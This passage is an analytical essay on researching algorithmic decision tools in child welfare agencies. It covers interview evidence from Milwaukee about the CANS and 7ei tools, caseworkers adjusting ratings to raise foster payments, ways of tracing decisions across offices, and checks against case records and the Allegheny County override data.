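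Confidentiality is also at risk, because the study had only one clinical therapist. The interviewer can usually pass on the idea without saying where it came from.

### What 80% of 20 people can show

Saxena and colleagues give percentages for many of their interview findings. For example, 80% of interviewees (16 of 20) said that CANS left no room for judgement calls. Such a percentage looks like a survey result, so calculating how precise it would be if it were one would be useful.

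The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval for 16 out of 20 runs from 56.3% to 94.3%. To find the lower limit, one looks for the true share *p* at which a random sample of 20 would contain 16 or more such people only 2.5% of the time:

Σ (from *k* = 16 to 20) C(20, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)²⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.025

The lower limit is the solution, *p* = 0.563. The upper limit, 0.943, is the share at which 16 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Even a perfect random sample would therefore leave open whether just over half of the staff held this view or nearly all of them did.

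The Milwaukee sample was not random. The eight supervisors in the study would have managed 48 to 64 case managers, at six to eight each, yet case managers made up only a tenth of the interviewees. If case managers think differently from their supervisors, the true share could lie outside the interval, and interviewing more supervisors would not help. The interviewees also attended many of the same meetings, where they could pick up each other's opinions.

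The interval is also valid only if the interviewer put the same question to everyone. All 20 people discussed CANS, but the percentages count those who "stated" that it had a particular effect. Where the figure is 80%, the other four people may have disagreed, or the conversation may never have reached the subject. The figure would be 80% if seven people raised the point themselves, nine agreed when asked, two disagreed and two were never asked. It would also be 80% if 16 people raised the point unprompted and four rejected it, which would be much stronger evidence.

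Some figures in the 2021 paper are also inconsistent. It gives 80% with a count of 18 for one criticism of CANS and 75% with a count of 17 for another, but 18 of its 20 participants would be 90%, and 17 would be 85%. Its participant table lists only 14 people as daily users of CANS, so at least four of the 18 who objected to the tool's inflexible, predictive design must have come from the other six. They may have known CANS well from meetings, but the figure is not a count of daily users.

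Comparisons between tools also need care. Interviewees were much more positive about 7ei, which their employer had developed, than about CANS, which the state imposed. Most of them spoke in the agency's offices to researchers working in partnership with it. This probably made the state's tool easier to criticise, although 11 interviewees did complain that 7ei added to a heavy workload. Counts of how many interviewees raised each criticism unprompted, agreed when asked or disagreed would be more useful than any of these percentages.

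### The attitudinal fallacy

Sociologists have long argued about how much interviews can reveal about behaviour. Jerolmack and Khan (2014), in *Talk Is Cheap*, use the term "attitudinal fallacy" for the mistake of inferring what people do in a situation from what they say about it. They argue that many interview and survey researchers make this mistake routinely.

Their argument is strongest if we assume that everyone is honest. People work out what to do together, and what they do depends on the setting, whereas an interviewer hears from one person away from that setting. A supervisor may sincerely say that professional judgement comes first, but what happens in the next meeting may depend on who opens the laptop, whether a colleague objects and how close the court deadline is. The supervisor cannot report the effect of a conversation that has not happened yet. Interviewing 50 more supervisors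 would not solve the problem, because each would also be alone with the interviewer.

Tavory (2020), in *Interviews and Inference*, revisits a classic 1934 study by Richard LaPiere. LaPiere visited 251 hotels, restaurants and camping sites in the United States with a young Chinese couple, and only one turned them away. Months later he asked the same businesses whether they would accept a Chinese guest, and more than 90% of the answers were no. Later research found the opposite among American employers, who discriminated more in hiring than they had admitted. The gap between what people say and what they do can run in either direction, so a researcher cannot correct for it with a standard adjustment.

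Several sociologists replied to Jerolmack and Khan. Cerulo's *Reassessing the Problem* (2014) draws on the same research on culture and cognition to offer three suggestions for moderating the critique. Tavory counts Cerulo among those who think interviewers can get around the worst of these problems.

Lamont and Swidler, whose 2014 reply Tavory quotes, object to the idea that interviews exist to predict behaviour. They see interviews mainly as a way to learn about people's "representations, classification systems, boundary work, identity, imagined realities and cultural ideals". Talk is also a kind of action. On this view, much of what the Milwaukee interviews achieved remains valuable even if interviews are poor predictors of behaviour. Staff there often cited a "study" showing that 7ei led to better outcomes for children, and used it to argue that courts should trust their judgement. Only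 the programme director could find the study. The interviews are good evidence that people believed in the study and used it in arguments, whether or not 7ei works.

In another reply, Stephen Vaisey argued that what people say is a fairly good guide to what they do. Tavory cites a meta-analysis that found an average correlation of 0.52 between the two. That is high for social science, but squaring it gives 0.27, so differences in what people say account for only about a quarter of the variation in what they do.

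Tavory argues that different parts of one interview support different conclusions. Answers about who did what, and when, can be used cautiously as evidence about events outside the interview. One Milwaukee case manager described colleagues looking at the sex-trafficking checklist and asking of a teenager's partner, "Is that her boyfriend or her pimp?" A researcher could check this account of a particular case with others who were there. A supervisor's remark that CANS is used to "barter off children" conveys how the supervisor sees the system, but the supervisor might put it differently to a judge or a foster parent. Answers to hypothetical questions that a worker has never had reason to consider, such as how many dollars a fairer score would be worth, may reveal nothing outside the interview.

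Tavory also points out that talk can change later behaviour because other people hear it. A Chinese couple who knew that a hotel claimed to refuse Chinese guests would probably have stayed away, so the hotel would never have had to act on its claim. Similarly, if a supervisor in an agency is known to dislike risk scores, colleagues may stop bringing them up, and the supervisor will rarely have to decide whether to follow one. An interviewer can look for this by asking whether the worker has told colleagues what they said in the interview.

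The two sides are closer than the word "fallacy" suggests. Jerolmack and Khan call self-reports "of limited value" in explaining behaviour, which still leaves them some value. Jerolmack later co-wrote a study of why people harmed by fracking still support it, and Small and Cook list it among studies that rely at least partly on interviews. Tavory accepts that there is no rule for predicting what people will do from what they say in an in-depth interview. Small and Cook accept that most actions probably have no motive that the person thought about beforehand, that a motive differs from a cause, and that nobody can recover motives with complete accuracy.

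But Small and Cook also give two reasons why observation cannot replace interviews. An observer can see that someone did not act, but not whether the person decided against it. And people with less power often hide their motives from those above them. Both reasons apply to frontline work. In Milwaukee, 18 of the 20 interviewees acknowledged that caseworkers changed CANS answers to raise payments. The observer saw little of this in permanency consultations because foster parents, case managers and supervisors negotiate these payments among themselves. The interviewees had no obvious reason to invent a practice that could embarrass them, so their accounts are credible evidence that it happened, but much weaker evidence of how often it happened or how much money was involved.

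### Snow's three kinds of use

The dispute matters for any study that uses interviews to classify how people work with software. Snow (2021), in *From Satisficing to Artificing*, interviewed frontline workers about their algorithmic tools and distinguished between ignoring a tool, deferring to it, and combining it with their own judgement, which Snow calls "artificing". Combining was the most common and deference was rare.

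Interviews are enough for Snow to show that workers describe their practice in these three ways. They are also the natural way to find out whether workers see value in a tool and how they think it works, two of the conditions that Snow connects with how they use it. A researcher would need the tool's documentation to check whether workers are right about how it works, but watching them use it would add little.

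The claim that workers mostly combine tools with their own judgement needs to be checked by observation, because it is also the most respectable answer to give in an interview. A professional may not want to admit to doing whatever the computer recommends, or to ignoring a system that the employer paid for. If few workers report deferring to a tool, deference may be rare, or workers may be reluctant to admit it. Some Allegheny County workers did admit to following high scores against their own judgement, so interviewers can sometimes overcome this reluctance, but these admissions don't show how many others kept quiet.

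A researcher who saw a worker pass over a score would still have to ask whether the worker had read it first. Observation also would not show that understanding a tool causes workers to combine it with their own judgement, because workers who already like a tool may take more trouble to understand it. To separate these explanations, a researcher could compare the same workers before and after training, ideally alongside a similar group who had not yet been trained.

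Snow's categories may also fit decisions better than people. Suppose a worker says in an interview that the score is "one factor among many", and a researcher then observes this worker in 12 episodes. In seven, nobody opens the score. In four, it agrees with what the worker already thought, and in one the worker changes a decision after seeing it. From the interview, the researcher would class this worker as someone who combines the tool with judgement. But only one episode shows clear influence, and the four in which the score matched the worker's view could reflect either agreement or indifference. The researcher could take those four back to the worker and ask what would have happened if the score had been different. Transcripts like those from Douglas County would also help, since they preserve what people said before they knew the score.

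## Tracing decisions from one meeting across a whole system

A researcher who observes a meeting and then interviews the people who attended can learn how one team used a tool on one day. But the meeting is only one step in a longer process. Before it, someone reported the family, a state investigator substantiated the allegation, and a case manager asked the foster parents how the child was behaving. Software turned the answers into a care level and a payment. Later, a judge will decide whether the child goes home. Few of these people ever meet, and most rely on what someone else wrote down.

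To study the system beyond the meeting, the researcher has to follow a case, a form, or something else that connects several workplaces. Each choice requires different permissions and presents different obstacles.

### Following one case over time

The researcher picks cases as they arrive, before anyone knows how they will turn out, and lists the decisions likely to follow, such as the first assessment, the placement, the payment, each review and the court hearing. The researcher tries to be present for each decision and asks the people involved what they received from the previous step and what they sent on. These handovers matter because an office can respond only to what reaches it. Even if caseworkers argued at length over a child's care level, the level cannot have influenced the judge directly if nobody at the court saw it.

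Following a case requires lasting consent from the family, permission from every organisation that handles the case, and a worker willing to tell the researcher when something is about to happen. In the 15-month English study, researchers had unusually good access but still saw only about a third of one family's encounters with professionals. Researchers can lose track of a case when a court closes a hearing, a child moves to another county or a case manager quits. Families may also withdraw, especially if they are in dispute with the agency.

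This approach also tends to miss decisions that nobody makes case by case. A state's payment rates affect every foster child there, but a researcher who follows one child sees the rate only as a number on a screen.

### Following a form between offices

The sociologist Dorothy Smith's institutional ethnography is better suited to finding out where that number came from. *Why good social workers do bad things* (Langston, 2021) uses it to study an English children's services department, which it gives the pseudonym Middleshire. The researcher begins from the standpoint of one group, here the social workers, and looks for tensions between their daily work and the official descriptions of it. Smith calls these tensions the problematic. The researcher then traces the "ruling relations", the connections through which people elsewhere, often strangers, organise that work.

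These connections usually run through texts. Smith uses the word broadly for anything that carries the same instructions or knowledge to many places, including forms, photographs and videos. Langston gives the example of a food bank voucher. A social worker fills in the request form, but somebody else designed it, and another person's decisions determined what information goes on it. To trace such a form, a researcher can ask who designed it, who reads it next, what that reader can do with it, and what happens to facts that don't fit any of the boxes.

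Langston, a former social worker, spent 312 hours in Middleshire over 22 weeks and observed seven departments. One trail began with an expenses form. A social worker had parked illegally outside the office to collect two car seats, leaving a note in the window to explain, and got a fine anyway. The council had withdrawn its staff's free parking passes. A traffic warden told Langston that wardens issued fines despite such notes because a manager at a private contractor had set them a daily target. The social worker's manager refused the expenses claim, so the social worker paid the fine.

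An observer who stayed in the office would have seen only an annoyed employee filling in a form. Langston connects the episode to cuts in council budgets, and ultimately to the ideology behind them. The evidence for that last step is weaker, because Langston saw the form and spoke to the warden but did not trace the council's decision to contract out parking enforcement, which might have had other causes.

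Case files can also change in meaning as they move through a system. Langston read the court statement and chronology for a boy with autism whom the council had taken into foster care. A GP had originally asked for more support for his mother. In the chronology, the mother's decision to move him from a nursery she thought unsuitable counted as evidence that she was disruptive, while the council's plan to move him to another foster placement counted as meeting his needs. A social worker mentioned that the mother had grown up in care and had suffered sexual abuse, but the court statement did not include this. Langston, who has two autistic sons, describes crying over the file and wondering whether it was possible to be objective about it. This openness helps readers judge the interpretation, and another researcher could compare the same documents.

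For an algorithmic tool, the researcher needs a blank form, the manual, some completed examples and people to talk to at both ends. Families need not be involved at first, because a researcher can trace a blank form through much of the system without them. Closed offices make the tracing harder. In Middleshire, a senior manager kept Langston out of the team that receives new referrals because its room gave access to a police database. Staff from the team came out to discuss cases instead, and after about three weeks a police sergeant let Langston in to observe one case while the sergeant was present. Software can also put records out of reach. The Milwaukee agency has to record its cases in the state's data system but cannot download those records to examine its own practice, so even a helpful manager could not have handed over all of them.

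Institutional ethnographers also start out expecting distant powers to organise local work, so they can find control in almost any form they examine. They should therefore look for forms that people fill in and then disregard, as Milwaukee staff often seemed to do with the LPS rating.

### Working in several linked sites

The anthropologist George Marcus set out the idea of multi-sited ethnography in a 1995 article. He proposed that researchers define their field by following something, such as a group of people, an object, a story or a conflict, from place to place. In child welfare, a researcher might follow the same children and money through a hotline, an agency, a payments office and a court. The researcher needs separate permission at each site and enough time to understand its work.

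Studying several sites is not enough to trace a chain of decisions. Petersen (2021), in *Discretion and Public Digitalisation*, draws on three years of fieldwork in two Danish municipalities, at a family department in Syddjurs and a job centre in Gladsaxe. Both belonged to a research project on case-management software and worked under national rules, but the study did not follow cases from one to the other. Petersen could therefore compare how social workers used discretion in the two settings, but could not use the job centre to find out what happened to a Syddjurs family.

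Petersen's access was also uneven. In Syddjurs, repeated visits from 2017 to 2019 led to close relationships, invitations to internal meetings and, under confidentiality agreements, access to local systems. The fieldwork in Gladsaxe was shorter and the relationships less close. Workers at one site may seem more willing to bend a rule only because they have had longer to build trust in the researcher.

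It can be hard to decide where a chain of decisions begins, even within one office. In Syddjurs, the project covered claims by parents who lose earnings while caring for a disabled or seriously ill child. Petersen notes that such a claim can arise from another legal process, lead to one, or run alongside one. A researcher who starts with the claim form may miss the decision that prompted it.

### The "life of a case" diagram

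The Milwaukee researchers placed what they saw in meetings on the "life of a case" diagram they had drawn with caseworkers, rather than following a set of families from start to finish. Saxena and Guha divide the diagram into three coloured zones: yellow for the allegation and the state's investigation, orange for the agency's work, and blue for the courts.

The fieldwork took place in the orange zone. The researchers had no access to the hotline stage, and they learned about the courts mainly from agency staff, who often disagree with the courts. One supervisor complained that the legal parties who oppose sending a child home "are not in the [parent's] home every month". A lawyer for the district attorney might have answered that the family's history of violence mattered more than its recent progress, but the researchers did not interview any lawyers.

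Even in the orange zone, much happens that the researchers could not see from a meeting. Case managers visit homes, foster parents negotiate their pay, and fiscal liaisons (finance staff) approve it. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only tools teams use together, and that workers may use others alone, including some built into the state's data system.

The agency's diagram also shows only the customary legal process, and Saxena and Guha warn that real cases can differ significantly from it. An official chart is unlikely to show, for example, a worker changing an assessment because the only available foster home is at the wrong level. One remedy is to give caseworkers a copy and ask them to draw a recent case on top of it, marking every delay, repeat and shortcut. Any point where several workers leave the printed route is a good place to observe next.

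### ADMAPS as a coding scheme

The Milwaukee researchers organised their notes and transcripts using a framework called ADMAPS (Algorithmic Decision-Making Adapted for the Public Sector). Saxena and colleagues built it from earlier research on public administration, technology and society, and the design of computer systems. It has three elements, each with three dimensions.

Human discretion covers professional expertise, value judgments, and heuristic decision-making, which means using rules of thumb. Bureaucratic processes cover resources and constraints, administration and training, and laws and policies. Algorithmic decision-making covers the data a tool uses, the type of support it gives (predicting an outcome or guiding a discussion), and the uncertainty of its results. For each tool, the researchers coded whether interviewees described a positive effect on a dimension, a negative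 one or both:

| Element | Dimension | CANS | 7ei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human discretion | Professional expertise | Negative | Positive |
| | Value judgments | Negative | Positive |
| | Heuristic decision-making | Negative | Positive |
| Bureaucratic processes | Resources and constraints | Both | Positive |
| | Administration and training | Both | Both |
| | Laws and policies | Positive | Negative |
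| Algorithmic decision-making | Relevant data | Negative | Positive |
| | Type of decision support | Negative | Positive |
| | Degree of uncertainty | Negative | Positive |

ADMAPS prompts researchers to ask about budgets, training and the law, which they may forget when watching a worker and a screen. Under resources and constraints, for instance, the Milwaukee researchers report that caseworkers' annual performance reviews depended partly on submitting CANS on time. An observer at a planning meeting would be unlikely to discover this, but it helps explain why a worker might rush the assessment.

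It is harder to tell whether the framework finds links or imposes them. Saxena and colleagues say their case study empirically validates it. They applied nine dimensions to four tools and found an effect in all 36 combinations. These tools may affect an agency that widely, or the dimensions may be broad enough to fit almost any remark. For AST and LPS, they discuss value judgments and heuristics as a single finding, then enter the same percentage for each in the summary table, so one piece of evidence fills two cells.

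In the row for laws and policies, the code reflects whether the law supports the tool, while in most other rows it reflects whether the tool helps the worker. CANS gets a positive code because the state requires it, although interviewees often complained about the requirement. 7ei gets a negative code because the state does not require it, which frustrated staff who would have preferred it to CANS. Counting positives and negatives across rows would therefore add up different things.

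A cell also doesn't show the order of events. An entry such as "CANS has a negative effect on professional expertise" does not specify who did what or what happened next, so the researchers have to work out the sequence from the notes and interviews.

Saxena describes the later study as moving from interactions between single dimensions to interactions between the three elements. Its themes are the tools' impact on practice, the organisation and street-level decisions, so every theme involves an algorithm. This can give a tool too much credit or blame. All 20 interviewees said that most placement decisions depend mainly on which good foster homes are available. Saxena and Guha discuss this as an inconsistency that CANS has added to decision-making, but the shortage of good homes would remain if the state abolished CANS.

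Researchers could test the scheme by adding a code for "none of these" and reporting how often they used it. They could also ask a colleague who does not know the framework to read some of the notes and draw an arrow wherever one event seems to lead to another. Arrows that both the colleague and the researchers drew are less likely to be products of the framework.

### The CANS chain, link by link

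CANS has 104 items covering eight areas of a child's life. Its designers meant it to help people talk about a child's needs and plan care. The state later tied services, care level and pay to the answers. Saxena and Guha argue that the payment has become the outcome people care about most, and that it distorts the assessment.

An argument that traces decisions from one meeting across a whole system depends on several links, some with stronger evidence than others. A link is observed if the researcher saw one thing lead to another, and reported if someone described it in an interview. It is documented if a rule, manual or record sets it out, and inferred if the researcher pieced it together from other evidence.

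| Link | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Foster parents describe the child's behaviour to the case manager | Reported | Staff accounts only |
| The case manager turns the description into ratings | Reported | Staff described scoring on paper, then entering the answers in the system |
| The system computes services, care level and payment | Documented | The CANS training material sets out these outcomes |
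| Workers adjust the ratings | Reported | 18 of 20 interviewees acknowledged this for payments |
| Adjusted ratings send children to services they do not need | Reported | 12 of 20 interviewees |
| The higher payment keeps the child in the same home | Inferred | Supervisors recalled foster parents who left for lack of money |
| The altered ratings influence the next assessment | Partly reported, partly inferred | Data specialists described payments that kept rising |

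None of the links is graded as observed, because neither paper describes the observer watching a worker change a rating to raise a payment. Such a change would have been more likely to happen at a desk or on the phone than in a meeting. Payment did come up in 11 of the 15 planning meetings in the 2021 study, and a complaint made in front of colleagues helps support what people later said in private.

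The chain starts with a CANS assessment, which should draw on teachers and other people who know the child. But interviewees explained that case managers had time to speak only to the foster parents, whose payments depend on the result.

Saxena and Guha give three reasons for adjusting the ratings. Workers want to prevent another move for a child who has already had several, they consider the basic rate too low, and some foster parents press for higher payments. One supervisor described foster parents who had received $1,500 for a previous child and demanded the same for the next one, whatever that child needed.

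The 2023 paper calls gaming CANS "the only way" to keep supporting placements. In the 2021 paper, however, a supervisor said that workers can also request an "exceptional rate" for costs such as transport, therapy and school activities, without changing the ratings. The request takes extra time and a supervisor's approval, and this supervisor thought few workers would consider it with a form due the next day. Adjusting the ratings is therefore the easier option, not the only one, and an agency could respond by making the exceptional rate simpler to request, without changing the algorithm.

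Workers may also have reasons to adjust the ratings in opposite directions. Raising them increases the payment. But if CANS recommends a residential centre with no vacancies, staff change the ratings until it recommends a foster home or group home that has room, which presumably means lowering them. The agency's records therefore may not always exaggerate children's needs. Saxena and Guha report both practices but do not describe a case of a worker facing both pressures at once.

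The claim that higher pay preserves placements is plausible, since several supervisors remembered foster parents giving notice because they could not afford to continue. But supervisors would be more likely to remember such cases. To test the link, a researcher would need case records showing how many foster parents left despite an adjusted payment and how many stayed without one.

In the last link, the result of one assessment can influence the next, though not necessarily through the software. CANS is due every six months and covers the previous 30 days, so a worker could in principle start afresh each time. But foster parents remember what they were paid, and staff compare the new scores with the old ones to see whether the child is improving.

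An invented example shows how this comparison goes wrong. Suppose a single score summarises a child's needs. At the first assessment the accurate score is 20, but the worker enters 28 to secure a workable payment. Six months later the child is better and the accurate score is 14.

| Second entry | Change on record | Real change | Effect on payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (honest) | Down 14 | Down 6 | Large cut |
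| 28 (adjusted again) | None | Down 6 | No cut |

If the worker is honest the second time, the record shows more than twice the child's actual improvement, and the foster parents take a large pay cut just as their care is working. If the worker repeats the adjustment, the child seems to have made no progress. Either way, the record would mislead a therapist or judge who relied on it.

Data specialists at the agency told the researchers about several cases in which the payment kept rising, and blamed gaming. The specialists could see the payments in their data, but they were inferring the cause. Payments would also rise if a child's condition deteriorated or the state increased its rates. A researcher could ask to go through two or three of these cases with the specialist and the case manager together, comparing each rise with what was happening in the child's life at the time.

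Even if every link is common, the whole chain may not be. Suppose each of five links holds in 80% of cases. If the links are independent, all five hold in 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of cases. If the links always hold in the same cases, the figure is 80%. If the exceptions fall in different cases, it could be zero. Interviews about each link separately cannot distinguish between these possibilities, which is a good reason to follow at least a few children through the whole sequence.

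### Why 7ei looks different

The chain for 7ei is shorter, and more of it takes place in meetings, where a team scores a case and agrees on what to do. If the score for Regulation (how well the child copes with triggers of past trauma) starts to fall, supervisors arrange a consultation with a clinical supervisor and the team plans further steps. Saxena and colleagues saw staff use 7ei in all 55 meetings they attended, so they could directly observe the link between the discussion and the plan.

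No payment depends on 7ei, so staff lack the most obvious reason to adjust its scores. The agency's leaders refused to combine the seven scores into one index because they believed staff were more likely to manipulate an assessment tied to a single number. Only the person running the meeting, a permanency consultant or supervisor, needs training in the scoring rules, so everyone else is free to discuss the family.

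These differences support Saxena and Guha's view that what an organisation attaches to a score matters more than how complicated the calculation is. But the comparison favours 7ei for a reason unrelated to its design. The researchers sat in the meetings where teams used 7ei to think through cases, while much of the trouble with CANS happened in conversations they did not attend. If they had spent those months beside case managers at their desks, they might have seen workers rushing to enter 7ei scores too, especially since workers complained about the extra work.

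7ei may also have its own incentives. Supervisors and programme directors use the scores to check that cases are progressing, so a team might prefer to record an improvement. Neither paper reports this, so a researcher would have to look for it, perhaps by comparing the scores with the case notes that the agency stores alongside them.

The link from 7ei to better outcomes has the weakest support in this chain. According to Saxena and colleagues, the independent study that staff liked to cite found that teams using the agency's trauma-based approach had more stable placements and better progress towards permanent homes. But 7ei was only one part of a programme that also included extensive training, specialist supervision and new staff meetings. The training or the supervision might have produced the improvement without the scores. The agency also doesn't control what happens in court, where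 the district attorney's office can oppose a child's return because of the parents' past.

### Algorithmic refraction

CANS arrived as a way to discuss children and became what staff call the "rate-setting tool". A researcher who asks only how CANS changed the agency would miss how the state and the agency changed CANS. Christin (2020), in *The ethnographer and the algorithm*, uses the term algorithmic refraction for changes in both directions. In physics, refraction is the change in a wave's direction and strength as it passes from one medium into another. Christin applies the idea to changes that occur when people build an algorithm, spread it or use it in an existing organisation.

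The main example comes from newsrooms, where editors can see in real time how many people are reading each article. Christin compared American and French newsrooms and found that some dismissed the figures as "vanity metrics", while others welcomed them as democratic feedback from readers. The response depended on who was responsible for traffic, how prestigious the publication was, and how journalists thought of their audience. Christin compares the software to a prism because it reveals existing priorities and divisions, though it can also alter them.

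Christin and the sociologist Sarah Brayne found a similar contrast between US police departments and criminal courts. Staff in both feared that predictive tools would increase surveillance by managers and make their skills less valuable. Police departments applied the tools more strictly, partly because they are more hierarchical than courts.

A researcher can use refraction in an agency by recording what the tool's designers intended, how staff did the task before the tool arrived, and what staff and tool each look like now. In Milwaukee, the state attached payments to CANS, and experienced workers taught newcomers how to adjust the scores without raising suspicion. By contrast, the agency built training and meetings around 7ei. Both tools entered the same agency with the same staff and shortages, so its culture alone cannot explain the difference.

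The weakness is that Saxena and colleagues could not observe the work before the two tools arrived, because staff were already using both when fieldwork began in 2019. Christin's prism also combines two claims that researchers should keep separate. A tool may reveal an existing problem, such as the shortage of foster homes, or create a new one, such as a reason to exaggerate a child's symptoms. If Wisconsin separated payments from CANS, the shortage would probably continue while much of the exaggeration stopped. Such a change gives researchers the best chance to distinguish the two, if they start observing before it happens. Otherwise, they can ask long-serving staff how they set payments before CANS and check the answers against old forms.

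### When accounts differ by role

People in different jobs see different parts of a chain, so their accounts of a tool may conflict even if everyone is honest. A permanency consultation supervisor in Milwaukee said that case managers try to assess risks and needs, foster parents care about the rate, data specialists look for improvement in the scores, and the fiscal liaison wants the form on time. Most interviewees could not name one role or department that CANS belonged to.

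Suppose a child's CANS scores get worse over six months. Drawing on the Milwaukee interviews, three people might interpret this as follows:

| Role | What the person sees directly | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical therapist | The child in therapy | The child may be starting to face past trauma |
| Supervisor | Case managers under pressure from foster parents | Someone may have wanted a higher payment |
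| Data specialist | Scores and payments in many cases | Another example of payments that keep rising |

Percentages would be a poor way to combine these accounts, because each role's weight would depend on whom the researchers recruited. The only therapist would count for 5% of the sample and the supervisors for up to 40%, yet the therapist may be the only one of the three who can tell whether worse behaviour is part of recovery.

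It is more useful to keep the accounts separate and look for evidence that would distinguish them. If the child is reacting to therapy, a teacher will probably have noticed a change too. If the foster parents are exaggerating, the change may appear only in their description. A sudden rise in the payment to exactly the amount they received for their last child would also suggest that money is the motive. The therapist may be right about some children and the supervisor about others.

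The researcher should also ask what each person gains or loses, rather than infer it from their job title. Saxena and Guha cite an earlier study of CANS in which therapists detected more mental health needs than caseworkers did. Therapists were trained to notice these needs and earned money from treating them, while caseworkers had to arrange more appointments for every new need. In Milwaukee, however, caseworkers had a reason to report more needs because it helped them keep a foster home. People in the same job can therefore have reason to give higher ratings in one agency and lower ratings in another, depending on what a high score leads to.

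Some disagreements are about values, so more facts will not resolve them. Among the interviewees who acknowledged that workers gamed CANS, some saw it as unethical or unsound, while others thought this was simply how the system worked. Researchers can report both views, identify each speaker's role, and still draw a conclusion about how the gaming works.

Petersen starts from the social workers' perspective but argues that researchers should compare it with other people's. The largest gap in the Milwaukee study is the foster parents' perspective. Foster parents supply the descriptions that the ratings depend on, and staff accuse some of them of exaggerating for money, but the researchers interviewed only people who worked at the agency.

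## Checking fieldwork against case records and outcome data

Supervisors in Milwaukee remembered foster parents who gave up a child because the payment was too low. To find out how often this happened, a researcher would need more than the supervisors' memories and notes from their meetings. An agency's records might show it, because they also cover cases that no researcher saw.

Case notes are workers' written accounts of visits, calls and discussions. Decision logs are dated entries that software makes when someone opens a score or enters a decision. In a randomised trial, chance determines which teams or cases get a tool, so researchers can attribute a later difference in outcomes to the tool.

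| Source | What it adds to fieldwork | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Case notes | Work done between meetings | Anything the worker had no time or reason to write down |
| Decision logs | Every case, with times, scores and decisions | The reasons for a decision |
| Trials | The effect of giving staff the tool | How the effect came about |

### Matching records to fieldwork

Before using records to confirm or contradict fieldwork, the researcher should check that both cover the same period, the same version of the tool and the same decision.

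Allegheny County's screening tool shows why the version matters. According to Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, the version used until November 2018 predicted both foster placement and a repeat report, and used public benefits records. Its replacement predicts only placement and does not use those records. A worker who complained about "the score" in 2021 was therefore talking about a different calculation from the one behind the scores in the 2017 logs.

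It also matters whether the fieldwork and the records cover the same decision. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), nobody who handles a case after the screening decision sees the score. Interviews with the county's investigators therefore could not explain a pattern in its screening logs, even if the interviews and logs concerned the same families.

The strongest check matches each observed case to its log entries. The researcher gives each observed episode a code, and a data officer at the agency keeps the list that links codes to case numbers. The officer then returns the log entries with codes instead of names. Suppose the field notes show a team agreeing to close a referral at 10.14, and the log shows that someone first opened the score at 10.19. The score is then unlikely to have affected the team's decision. Without the field notes, the researcher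 would know only when someone entered the decision. That might be 10.25, which would make the score seem to have come first.

If the agency will not allow matching by case, the researcher can still compare overall rates. For example, if teams opened the score in 90% of observed meetings but in only 50% of all meetings that month, they may have been following the procedure more carefully when the researcher was present.

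### What case notes can reveal

An agency can hold far more case notes than a researcher could read, so some researchers use topic models to find patterns in them. A topic model treats each note as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a set of words that tend to occur together. In the common version, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the chance that a word *w* appears in a note *d* is:

P(*w* | *d*) = Σₖ P(*w* | topic *k*) × P(topic *k* | *d*)

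The software estimates both quantities on the right from the text alone. It might produce a topic whose most common words are "visit", "cancel", "car" and "reschedule". The researcher then reads the notes in which that topic is prominent and names it.

Saxena, who led the Milwaukee study, later applied LDA to child welfare narratives to examine how they present risk. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, which Saxena and Guha wrote with colleagues and staff from a Canadian child welfare agency, reports that topic models have also uncovered "invisible work" by caseworkers that ethnographic studies had not accounted for. Fieldwork based on meetings could miss such work. A caseworker may spend all afternoon rearranging a cancelled visit, but nobody is likely to describe the phone calls in an hour-long consultation about the child's future.

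The share of text on a topic in case notes is a poor measure of the time spent on it. A worker may write 300 words about a ten-minute argument and six about a three-hour drive. Workers also know that a supervisor or a court may read the notes. They are likely to record that a parent missed a visit because it could matter at a hearing. They have less reason to record that they skipped a risk score because the page was slow to load. If the notes never mention a score, the researcher should therefore not conclude that nobody used it.

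Even two records that the same workers produce can disagree. *How to train a bad algorithmic caseworker* (2022) compares caseworkers' notes with their scores on the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, a questionnaire that more than 30 US states have adopted. The scores did not reflect what the workers had written about risk in the family. The form may have no place for much of what the notes describe, or workers may have chosen answers to get a particular result, as staff did with CANS in Milwaukee. Watching workers complete the form and write the note could help to show which was happening.

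Large language models can search notes for something more specific than a topic. The Canadian agency worried that some families stayed involved with it longer than necessary. It writes a service plan for each family, with objectives, activities and reasons, and the researchers wanted to know whether software could track progress on these goals through the later notes. They used BERTopic, a newer topic model, to find themes common to the plans and the notes. They then used Llama 3.1 to identify which notes in a smaller sample concerned the plan's goals, running it on local computers because the files were sensitive. To check its output, they labelled the same notes by hand.

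The tools could show whether a case was following its plan or departing from it, but they could not detect the course of cases that depended on social workers' professional judgement, where staff most wanted help. For fieldworkers, this suggests using a language model to find notes worth reading and leaving the interpretation to a person.

Checking by hand matters even for a simple search. Suppose 50 notes out of 1,000 discuss a risk score, and a model flags 60, of which 40 are correct. A third of the flagged notes are wrongly flagged and a fifth of the relevant notes are missed, even though the total of 60 is close to the true count. If the missed notes are mostly those in which a worker politely disagreed with the score, the researcher will underestimate disagreement.

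### Overrides in Allegheny County

Cheng and colleagues used the county's records to examine whether hotline workers reduced or increased the tool's racial disparities. They compared workers' decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more out of 20. The policy would have investigated 71.0% of Black children and 51.0% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Workers who had the tool investigated 61.8% and 52.8%, a gap of 9 points.

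Setting the threshold at 15 made the contrast larger, since only one other threshold from 10 to 20 would have given a wider gap. But the workers' gap was smaller than the tool's at every threshold the researchers tried. They also had a good reason to choose 15, because the tool's "high risk" label begins there.

In April 2022 the county told the researchers that it used different data for its own analysis. Some of the identification numbers in the original files were wrong, and there was a better way to exclude families with open cases. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, reran everything within days of receiving the new files:

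| | Original data | County's new data |
|---|---|---|
| Entries after the tool arrived (one child in one referral) | 51,750 | 35,697 |
| Racial gap, tool alone | 20 points | 17.9 points |
| Racial gap, workers with the tool | 9 points | 7.1 points |
| Racial gap, workers before the tool | 11.3 points | 7.8 points |
| Accurate decisions, tool alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accurate decisions, workers with the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |

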